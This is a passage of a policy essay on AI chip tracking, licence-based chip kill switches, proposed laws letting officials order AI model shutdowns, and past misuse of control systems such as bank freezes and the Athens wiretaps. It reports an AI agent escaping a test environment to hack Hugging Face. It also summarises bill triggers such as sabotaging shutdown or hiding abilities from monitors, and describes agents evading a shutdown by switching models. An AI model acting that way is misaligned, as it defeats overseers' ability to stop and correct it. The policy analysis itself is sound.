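In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the proposed requirements for compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. Their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed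 his account. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) adds that in September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found signal-based checks to be the cheapest option.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as neoclouds. They must use it to verify which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. The software estimates location from data that the servers send and from the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person.

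Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. That is a small share of the world's stock, since Anthropic alone was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s a year earlier. Nvidia has not disclosed what will happen to a company that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The company might lose its status as an official Nvidia partner. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify for that status.

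No statute required Nvidia's new policy, but the company was under heavy pressure. Its chief executive was due before three congressional committees that week, and prosecutors were investigating one of its customers, Megaspeed of Singapore, over suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it obeys export law. The policy fits the stated danger well, and there is no sign that officials wanted it for anything else. But in less than a year, a tool that customers used to look after their own machines became one that the American government uses to audit them. Nvidia did this by changing its terms of sale, and few of its customers can easily buy elsewhere.

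### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking by law. Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a companion bill. The original text, published by Huizenga's office as the *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. A House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had added the Act to its version of the annual defence bill.

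Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, gave it on 3 December. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, cites unnamed people who say the Act went into the final defence package with minimal changes. Congress had not passed that package as of 4 December, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed detailed rules for tracking chips in June. If the final law follows them, the commerce secretary would study the options and report to Congress within 210 days. Within a year of enactment, the secretary would have to require exported AI data-centre chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Ways to comply include timed signals, on-site counts by inspectors, and certification by an American company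 that keeps secure control of its chips abroad that none are missing.

Several of the powers in this text would be useful to an official with other motives:

- The secretary may keep a record of exported chips with the location and "current end-user" of each. The text doesn't define an end-user, so it is unclear whether the record would name the cloud company or the developer renting from it.
- Requirements may vary "by party". A company with a good record may need less checking, but an official could also accept a signed statement from a friendly company and demand constant electronic checks from a critic.
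- The secretary may add any country to the list of destinations of concern.
- The Act would adopt the provision that exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a company would struggle to challenge any of this in court.

These duties apply to chips abroad, and the Act cannot be read as requiring them for chips in the United States. An American developer that trains its models at home would therefore be largely unaffected, but one that rents chips in Norway or Malaysia might appear in the record.

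The Act may still allow the secretary to require mechanisms stronger than tracking. It says that nothing in it may be "construed to direct" the secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. That wording does not prohibit the secretary from choosing to require one. The Act also lets the secretary require "enhanced" mechanisms after studying any method that seems appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and it leaves all existing export control powers intact. Supporters nevertheless say the Act rules out anything stronger than tracking, and *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, claims that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

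A supporter could reply that every mechanism the Act gives as an example is a way of checking on chips, and that Congress is unlikely to have named kill switches just to leave them available. A judge might well agree, if the question ever reached court. The Act clearly does not require a kill switch, but replacing "direct" with "authorise" would make it much harder for a future secretary to argue that it permits one.

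### Stop orders and expiring licences

A chip that obeys remote commands must be able to tell real commands from fake ones, usually by checking a digital signature. The issuer signs each command with a private key that it keeps secret, and the manufacturer builds the matching public key into every chip. The public key can check a signature but can't produce one.

With a stop order, the chip runs normally until it receives a signed shutdown command addressed to it. A smuggler can defeat this by keeping the chip off any network that could deliver the command. A law-abiding company whose machines serve customers over the internet can't do that as easily, so a stop order works best against the owners who are least likely to warrant one.

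An expiring licence makes stopping the default. The chip may run for a set time or do a set amount of computing, then stops unless it receives a new signed licence. A disconnected chip can't receive one, so it will stop when its current licence runs out. Expiring licences therefore work much better against smugglers, but they also make every honest owner depend on the issuer's continued cooperation.

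The main proposals favour licences. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Aarne, Fist and Withers propose that AI chips carry a secure module that could enforce operating licences and help owners prove facts about how they use the chips. Companies already use similar technology, they note, for example to stop people installing unauthorised apps on iPhones, but they think it needs strengthening before anyone relies on it against a determined government. They also argue that such a system needs neither secret monitoring nor a back door. That is true if the system's rules are public, but owners still couldn't run their chips without a licence.

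A RAND report of the same year, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Kulp and colleagues, examines two designs that might let companies sell chips abroad that would otherwise be barred from export. One is offline licensing, in which each licence allows a limited amount of computing. The other, called a fixed set, lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small group of other chips chosen in advance, so that a buyer can't combine many small purchases into one large training cluster. A fixed set gives officials far less leverage than a licence, because the limit is in place from the start and there is no renewal for them to withhold later.

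Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposes a quicker route: a licensing system delivered as a firmware update, without new hardware. The chip would need to check that its firmware is genuine, block older versions, and keep count of its licences in secure memory. Nvidia's H100 appears from public documents to have all three features, and Petrie thinks existing chips could support licensing within a year. He accepts that someone with physical access and expensive equipment could break the system, but doubts they could do so reliably for thousands of chips.

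These are designs and feasibility studies. No leading AI chip is publicly known to need a regulator's licence to run, and Sastry and colleagues were right to call this kind of enforcement speculative.

### Who holds the signing key

The issuer could be the chip's manufacturer, a government agency or some new body. The manufacturer is the obvious candidate because it already signs the firmware for its chips. Officials would then not hold the key, but developers would be protected only to the extent that the manufacturer could resist government orders. Nvidia, for example, is an American company that needs export licences for much of its business, so officials could use those licences to press it to stop a customer's chips. The manufacturer would also gain power over its customers, some of which, like Google, design rival chips. Some designs divide the key among several holders so that none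 can act alone.

A single issuer can fail in several ways, and the result depends on which mechanism the chips use.

| What happens to the issuer | Stop order | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| Officials capture it | They can stop the connected chips of any owner they choose | They can stop any owner's chips by not renewing the licences |
| A hacker steals the key | The hacker can stop connected chips everywhere | The hacker can keep unlicensed chips running, but can't stop any with the key alone |
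| It falls silent | All chips keep running | All chips eventually stop |

A licensing office could plausibly stop responding. The US federal government shut down for 43 days in autumn 2025, and if a licensing office had closed for all of that time, every 30-day licence would have run out. A sensible law would keep the office open or extend licences automatically, though an automatic extension would also help a smuggler who was about to lose a licence.

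An official who gains control of the issuer of expiring chip licences can also stop the chips by delaying renewal, as with a licence for a model. This leaves less evidence than a stop order. A judge can keep chips running by suspending a stop order, but suspending a refusal to renew would still leave the owner without a licence. The judge would have to order officials to issue one, which courts are usually more reluctant to do in matters of national security.

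Officials can single out one company because the system works on individual chips. If smugglers divert 5,000 chips, the issuer must be able to disable those 5,000 and leave millions of others running. But an issuer with a record of who owns which chips can use the same function on a company that has criticised the government. A switch that could only stop every chip at once would be much harder to misuse in this way, but almost as hard to use against smugglers, because either use would also shut down the government's friends and a good part of the economy.

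### How quickly a withheld licence would work

Suppose every chip needs a new licence every 30 days, and the issuer staggers the dates so that about the same number of each developer's chips come up for renewal each day. If the issuer stopped renewing a developer's licences, its chips would run for another 15 days on average. A developer with 60,000 chips would lose about 2,000 a day and have none running after 30 days.

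The damage could come faster than the average suggests. AI servers commonly hold eight chips that work together. If the renewal dates within a server are independent, the chance that all eight are still running after three days is

(1 − 3/30)^8 ≈ 0.43.

By then, only a tenth of the chips would have stopped, but more than half the servers would have at least one stopped chip. A better design would renew each server's chips together, which would keep 90% of the servers fully working.

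In the California case, Anthropic waited 17 days for a preliminary injunction. Over that time without renewals, the developer in this example would have lost 34,000 of its 60,000 chips, or 57%, with 30-day licences. With staggered 180-day licences, it would have lost only about 9%, but a smuggled chip would also run for an average of 90 days after the issuer discovered the theft, instead of 15. Renewing early helps somewhat. If owners replaced 30-day licences ten days before they ran out, no chip would stop in the first ten days, and a smuggled chip would run for 20 days on average. Longer licences protect honest developers but also let smugglers use chips for longer, so whoever sets the period has to decide which mistake is worse.

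### China, Nvidia and the H20

In the summer of 2025 these proposals caused a dispute over Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed for Chinese customers to comply with American export rules. The H20 may never have contained tracking or remote-disabling features. On 31 July, shortly after Washington had agreed to let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

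Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely. In a longer statement a few days later, it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports. It argued mainly that such features would give hackers a way in. It also rejected the comparison with features for finding or locking a phone remotely, because the phone's owner controls them.

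The argument about control is the stronger of the two. A kill switch protects the chip's owner if the owner controls it, but if someone else does, that person has power over the owner. It would also increase the risk from hacking, but that risk already exists. Nvidia has to guard the key that signs its firmware, and a thief who obtained it could do a great deal of harm today. Nvidia also had a strong commercial reason to make these arguments, since it was trying to keep selling in China.

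China's regulator published no evidence of a back door in the H20. It may have been sincerely worried, but it also had an interest in moving Chinese companies to Chinese chips, and officials soon discouraged those companies from buying the H20. Nvidia could hardly prove that the chip had no hidden function. An American proposal to control exported chips can therefore reduce American companies' sales before anyone has built the control, and give other countries another reason to develop their own chips.

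### Does tracking lead to disabling?

Opponents of tracking often treat it as the first step towards a kill switch. Technically, a location check supplies part of what a switch would need, because the chip can already prove its identity and communicates regularly with an outside server. To turn that into an expiring licence, someone would have to add:

1. firmware that stops the chip when it has no valid licence;
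2. a clock or counter that the owner can't reset;
3. protection against reinstalling the older firmware;
4. an issuer able to sign licences reliably for millions of chips.

If Petrie is right about the H100, the first three could come in an update. Owners of existing chips could refuse to install it, but they would probably also miss later security fixes. The issuer might take the longest to create, because a mistake there could stop data centres that hospitals and banks rely on. A stop order would not need the clock or the regular renewals.

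A remote kill switch would be much harder to require legally in chips sold in the United States than in exported chips. For exports, a commerce secretary might try to require one as an "enhanced" mechanism, despite the clause about kill switches. The Act has no such opening for domestic chips, so an official would need a new statute or a bold interpretation of an existing one. But manufacturers usually prefer to make one version of a product, so if exported chips needed a switch, chips sold in America could contain a dormant one too. Congress could then authorise its use without having to require its installation.

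The best evidence that tracking might lead to remote disabling comes from Foster, the Act's co-sponsor. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill with two parts, one to track chips and one to prevent them from starting up without a proper licence. The Act that is now close to passing contains only the tracking part. According to Infobae, Foster intends to propose the other part next year, in a bill that would require licences for operating advanced processors and make each chip verify its licence before connecting. His reason is that tracking can show that someone has diverted a chip but can't stop them from using it.

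Congress has so far taken up only the tracking half of Foster's plan, and he will need another vote for remote disabling. Tracking would make that vote easier to win, because the identities, records and servers would already exist. Each report of a diverted chip that nobody could switch off would also strengthen the case for his bill.

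## Laws that let officials order a model shut down

If officials can order a developer to switch off its own model, they don't need to control the chips. Two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026 would give them that power, and a British MP has proposed a similar power for data centres. A third American bill would require developers to build a shutdown switch but let them decide when to use it. None of the four proposals had become law by early December.

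### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during an internal test that prompted the models to attempt advanced hacking. Two days after the disclosure, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the kill switch bill in the House of Representatives.

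The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, slightly less than the threshold in Biden's reporting rule. The Act applies only if the company also offers the system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If a court applied "such technology" to each model separately, the Act would not cover a model launched in June until January, because the model would have earned nothing the year before.

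These limits could change without another vote in Congress. The homeland security secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The factors to consider include anything else the secretary thinks relevant.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts, or shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the government would get no shutdown control of its own and no direct access to developers' servers. The company would carry out the order. A switch built into chips could work without the company's cooperation.

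The secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could give an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
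- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the trigger about unintended conduct requires any particular amount of harm. The bill excludes events during red-teaming or other structured testing. This exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately provoke models into deceiving them, and companies would have a reason to test less thoroughly if finding a problem risked a shutdown.

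The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but doesn't need their agreement, and all three work for the same president. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company must then preserve the model file and its operating records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has obeyed. The secretary must report every order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. It also sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for ending it.

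A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue, but the bill doesn't require the court to expedite the case.

A developer could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the law, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Those fines might not deter the largest developers. The hypothetical developer in the earlier shutdown example lost $25.8 million a day in revenue, so it would lose more by obeying than by paying the fine. But the attorney general could also sue, and defying a court order is much riskier than paying a fine.

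### The FRONTIER Act

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the other US House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Most of it concerns published safety plans, audits and incident reports, but section 8 lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model. It applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. It also covers development and internal use, so the secretary could stop a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

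The secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines fairly narrowly. The model must be likely to contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also result from the model helping someone make a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere and lawful activity by the federal government.

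The order comes in two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. The secretary must normally warn the developer and let it fix the problem first, but can skip this by stating in writing that the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show adequate evidence for it, though the secretary may choose the hearing officer.

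A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To extend the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. Final orders last 90 days, and the secretary can renew them as often as new findings justify. The secretary must publish final orders, with some redactions, and must send every order to congressional committees within three days. Disobeying an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully disobeys could go to prison for up to ten years.

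Courts can review a final order but, with one constitutional exception, can't review a provisional order until a final one follows it. A secretary who lets a provisional order expire without issuing a final one may therefore never have to defend it in court. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), mentions hearings and court review but omits this restriction.

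Section 8 also takes power away from officials, including the president, because it is the only law they may use to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any attempt to evade this limit. Section 8 would have made the June order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models harder to justify, but would not have stopped the Pentagon's blacklisting, which was based on a different kind of risk. An official could also try to avoid the limit by saying that an export restriction was about foreign access, not catastrophe.

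### A switch that the company controls

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a much simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to put a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

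Kennedy's bill doesn't let officials order a shutdown, so they can't misuse that power. But it relies on the developer to stop a profitable product even when doing so may ruin the company. An official could still press the company to use its shutdown switch, and the company could no longer reply that it had no way to stop the model.

### The British amendment

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding shutdown powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential computer systems. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that the campaign group worked with him on the proposal and that more than ten MPs from several parties support it.

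*"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running there. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that important computer systems have been compromised, that an AI system contributed to this, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

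Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and rehearse for emergencies. They could reopen only after reporting the incident and taking steps to prevent another. Within seven days of a shutdown order, the minister would have to explain it to Parliament and try to arrange a debate.

The amendment is unusual in letting the High Court award compensation. But the court challenge it describes applies only to enforcement by officials, such as closing a building or turning off its systems, and it doesn't mention a challenge to the original shutdown order. A company could probably still challenge that order through judicial review, the ordinary way to contest a minister's decision in Britain, but the court would not have the powers that the amendment gives it in enforcement cases.

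| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | British amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | A government minister |
| What justifies it | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk | Compromised systems and a catastrophic risk |
| How long it can last | No limit | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit |
| When a court can step in | At once | After a final order, except for some constitutional claims | Not stated for the shutdown order itself |

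### Silencing a model before an election

Suppose newspapers and opposition campaigns rely on a lawful model that has hurt nobody, and an official who can order it shut down wants it offline for the last 35 days before an election.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the official can act only after an incident has occurred outside testing. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that disobeys its developer in a "high-stakes context", a term the bill doesn't define. If a developer told its chatbot not to recommend candidates and it once recommended one anyway, the official could argue that an election is a high-stakes context. Shutting down an entire model over one answer would be hard to call proportionate. But the official would have plenty of incidents to choose from, because companies must report them within 15 days.

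A secretary might be more tempted to misuse a smaller order than a shutdown. The secretary may also order the company to suspend accounts that the secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's own terms of service. After a genuine incident, the secretary could try to add a newspaper's account to the order. The company could object that the newspaper had nothing to do with the incident, but the model's other customers would not notice the suspension.

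The company could go straight to the appeals court. In Anthropic's case, that court took 30 days to refuse an emergency request and 200 days to rule. If it took 30 days again, even a successful emergency request would restore the model only five days before the vote, though judges can move faster, especially before an election.

The FRONTIER Act initially seems less useful to the official, because nothing a model says about politics comes close to the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The official would have to claim a risk involving weapons, hacking or loss of control, which might sound plausible for a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Independent auditors licensed under the bill must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk in a model they assess, so the absence of an alert would weaken the official's case. However, the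 secretary can act without one.

The official can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but the first can stay in force past the election even if the developer requests a hearing on the first day. The secretary can take until day 30 to decide, and the order can then run for another week, expiring on day 37, two days after the election. If the developer doesn't request a hearing, the order can last until day 45.

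The developer's best hope would be the exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A complaint that one order punished a company for its customers' politics doesn't obviously fit that exception. Courts are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims completely, so the developer might get a hearing, but it could lose days arguing over whether the court had the power to hear the case.

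The British wording would probably be the hardest to abuse, because the minister would have to identify a compromised computer system and connect the model to it. An English judge can also hear an urgent application within days. But Parliament dissolves 25 working days (about five weeks) before a general election, so there would be no Parliament to receive the minister's report or debate it during that time. Something similar could happen in the United States, where the House had only the week of 14 September to act before leaving until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. An order 35 days before the November vote would have reached committees while members were away campaigning.

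### Who decides, what stops, and when

Kevin Frazier and Lisa Klaassen make the main legal criticism of these proposals in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026), published by the legal website Lawfare. They object that it is "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would cover, and when it would be justified. They acknowledge the public anxiety behind the bills, citing a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

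The House bills name an official to decide, but they don't require anyone independent to agree. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the commerce secretary must consult an under-secretary for AI security, but the secretary appoints that person and can ignore the advice.

It is much less clear what an order would stop. In USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, said that turning off one building could be trivially easy. But a rogue agent may not depend on one building, or even one model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explained that an agent combines a model with a harness, a small program that gives the model its memory and instructions. If OpenAI's model stops responding, the harness can switch to Anthropic's or to a Chinese one. He thought only shutting down the whole internet would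 be certain to work.

That is a worst case, and cutting off a model could still slow an agent down or remove its most dangerous abilities. But an order will usually work more reliably against an ordinary company than against a rogue agent, because the company has known customers and an office where officials can deliver it. A shutdown could also do a lot of harm if hospitals or banks depend on the model. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the Act doesn't repeat that requirement for emergency orders, where the only similar safeguard is the word "proportionate".

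The Kill Switch Act, one of two House bills, defines too loosely when officials can order a shutdown, though it lets the company go to court immediately. The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, defines the danger tightly but prevents court review during the weeks when it would be most useful.

### The sponsors' case

Lieu and Moran argue that officials will stop dangerous models with or without a proper law, so they should have one. According to the press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic in June. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process". He has a good point, since the June order was vague and hard to challenge. Under his bill, officials would have to identify a particular incident, and the company could ask judges whether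 it had happened.

The Hugging Face breach is the sponsors' strongest evidence that the danger is real. They say OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its testing environment and hacked into another company. No federal law required OpenAI to be able to stop the model.

It is less clear whether their bill would have applied. The breach began in a structured test, which the bill excludes. The bill also covers systems offered to outsiders, but Broadband Breakfast reports that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agent left its controlled environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in such an environment. The bill may not have covered the June case either, because a safeguard that fails in a researcher's hands is not clearly a covered incident. The FRONTIER Act could have applied to both cases more easily, if the commerce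 secretary had found the potential harm large enough.

A larger problem is that the sponsors' bill doesn't replace the powers officials have been improvising with. An official who couldn't prove a covered incident could go back to using export controls. The argument that a defined power is safer works only if the new law also stops officials from using the old ones, as a clause in the FRONTIER Act partly does. A law that combined that clause and the 45-day limit with immediate access to a court would be considerably safer than either bill as introduced.

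Requiring developers to keep a working off switch is easier to defend than letting officials order its use, because a developer that can't stop its own model is dangerous whoever is in government. Congress could adopt only the requirement, as Kennedy proposes, but then nobody could compel a reckless developer to shut its model down.

### The bills in December 2026

The midterm elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress from January 2027. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The present Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must start again.

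The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted a vote before the session ended, and his election as chair of the House Democratic caucus on 18 November had given him more influence. The FRONTIER Act was also in committee, and its sponsors were revising it. According to a summary Trahan released on 19 November, the revised bill would let states keep stricter AI laws, which the original would have blocked in several areas. She had not yet published the new text, so the emergency powers could change as well. Kennedy's bill had lost its faster route through the Senate and would need an ordinary vote.

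Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain, because a Republican president faces a Democratic Congress. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate even if every Democrat voted for it. If he signed one, his own officials would be the first to use it, and Democrats would have given the power to shut down models to the administration that blacklisted Anthropic.

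Britain's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* reached the House of Lords on 17 June, according to its UK Parliament page, and peers were still considering amendments in September. There is no sign that MPs adopted Sobel's clause before sending the bill to the Lords, and such amendments rarely succeed without the government's support.

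## What became of comparable control systems

None of the proposed shutdown laws is in force, and most AI safety controls are too new to have much of a record. Older systems for watching and blocking people, such as banks' checks on customers, wiretaps and sanctions, have been in use for decades. Officials or hackers used several of them for new purposes, and courts, auditors and journalists later worked out what had happened.

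### Bank rules and charities

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its standards require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, a routine that Egan and Heim adapted for cloud companies. Each country writes its own laws to meet the standards, and the FATF publicly lists countries that fall short, which can make foreign banks reluctant to deal with them. Governments therefore have a good reason to pass strict financial laws, but they can also use the standards as a respectable excuse for harsh ones.

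The Financial Action Task Force's (FATF) Recommendation 8 is meant to stop terrorists from raising or moving money through non-profit organisations. FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) acknowledges that some countries have used it to justify restrictive laws, in some cases intentionally. It says governments have supervised non-profits intrusively, restricted their funding and bank accounts, and dissolved or expelled some of them. *Good Intentions*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says more plainly that states have found new ways to curtail human rights for political purposes.

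The synopsis names no countries and gives no count of cases. It also warns against blaming the rules for everything. Banks often drop whole categories of customers to avoid risk, and the FATF thinks they do so mainly because those customers are unprofitable, though compliance costs and fear of supervisors contribute. A charity that loses its account may never learn whether the bank closed it to save money or to satisfy an official.

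The misuse came to light largely because non-profits and other outsiders complained. Most of the FATF's regular evaluations of its members had left out possible abuses, even those that credible sources had widely reported. Correction was also slow. The FATF narrowed Recommendation 8 in 2016, but many countries still applied it too broadly, so it amended the text again in November 2023. RUSI's *FATF's Recommendation 8* welcomes the clearer definition, which excludes research and advocacy groups, and the discouragement of blanket measures. In July 2025 the FATF added a procedure for dealing with laws that unintentionally harm non-profits. ECNL's *FATF unintended consequences process* (2025) explains how campaigners can submit evidence and propose solutions. The FATF can embarrass a government that misuses its standards, but it can't repeal that government's laws.

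### Canada's frozen accounts

Canada's government openly used banks to freeze protesters' money. In early 2022, truckers and their supporters occupied central Ottawa and blocked border crossings to protest COVID-19 rules. On 14 February, the cabinet declared a public order emergency. JURIST (2024) reports that it empowered banks to freeze the accounts of people who broke the emergency regulations and directed the banks to pass on information about those people. The banks needed no court order, and the government protected them from lawsuits for complying. They could act within days because they already had to know who their customers were.

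The banks froze about 280 accounts containing roughly C$8 million. The government ended the emergency on 23 February, and its freezing powers ended too.

The freeze was public, so the dispute was over whether it was lawful. An official inquiry concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold for an emergency. In January 2024 the Federal Court disagreed. Justice Richard Mosley found that there had been no national emergency and that the government had violated protesters' rights to free expression and protection from unreasonable search. According to meadowlakeNOW, he criticised the government for not requiring that "some objective standard be satisfied" before banks froze an account.

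The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal on 16 January 2026. JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) reports that the judges relied on the statute's narrow definitions, which Parliament wrote in response to abuses under an older emergency law. Schmitz's *FCA rejects Ottawa’s ‘expansive’ view of cabinet authority* (2026) reports that the ruling was unanimous but might still go to the Supreme Court.

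The government had a real problem, since the blockades were disrupting trade and the police had struggled to clear Ottawa. The courts' rulings should make a future cabinet more careful. But the first ruling came almost two years after the freeze, too late to help anyone who couldn't pay rent in February 2022.

### Wiretaps in Athens and the United States

Telephone companies install equipment that lets the police listen to a suspect's calls with a court's permission. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis explain how intruders used such equipment to spy on the Greek government.

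Ericsson offered two pieces of interception software for the telephone switches it sold to Vodafone Greece. One copied a customer's calls to a police line. The other gave operators a screen for entering each warrant and kept a list of authorised taps, which an auditor could compare with the taps running on the network to find any that lacked a warrant. Vodafone received the copying software in a routine upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the warrant-management software, so it had no list to check any taps against.

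In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, somebody installed about 6,500 lines of hidden code that operated the copying software directly. The intruders tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, several ministers and some peace activists, and sent copies of the calls to other mobile phones. They also altered the switch so that typing six spaces after a harmless command turned off its activity log.

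The taps ran for about seven months. In January 2005 a faulty update by the intruders stopped text messages from arriving, and Ericsson's engineers found the code while looking for the cause. Vodafone quickly removed it, which probably warned the intruders. Vodafone then lost access records in an upgrade and destroyed its visitor books on the usual schedule. The Greek communications privacy regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

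The case shows that whoever gains control of a built-in function can use it, even if the owner never has. It doesn't show officials misusing a police power, because Prevelakis and Spinellis couldn't establish who was responsible. Spinellis cites the security researcher Matt Blaze, who saw the affair as evidence that interception systems become attractive targets.

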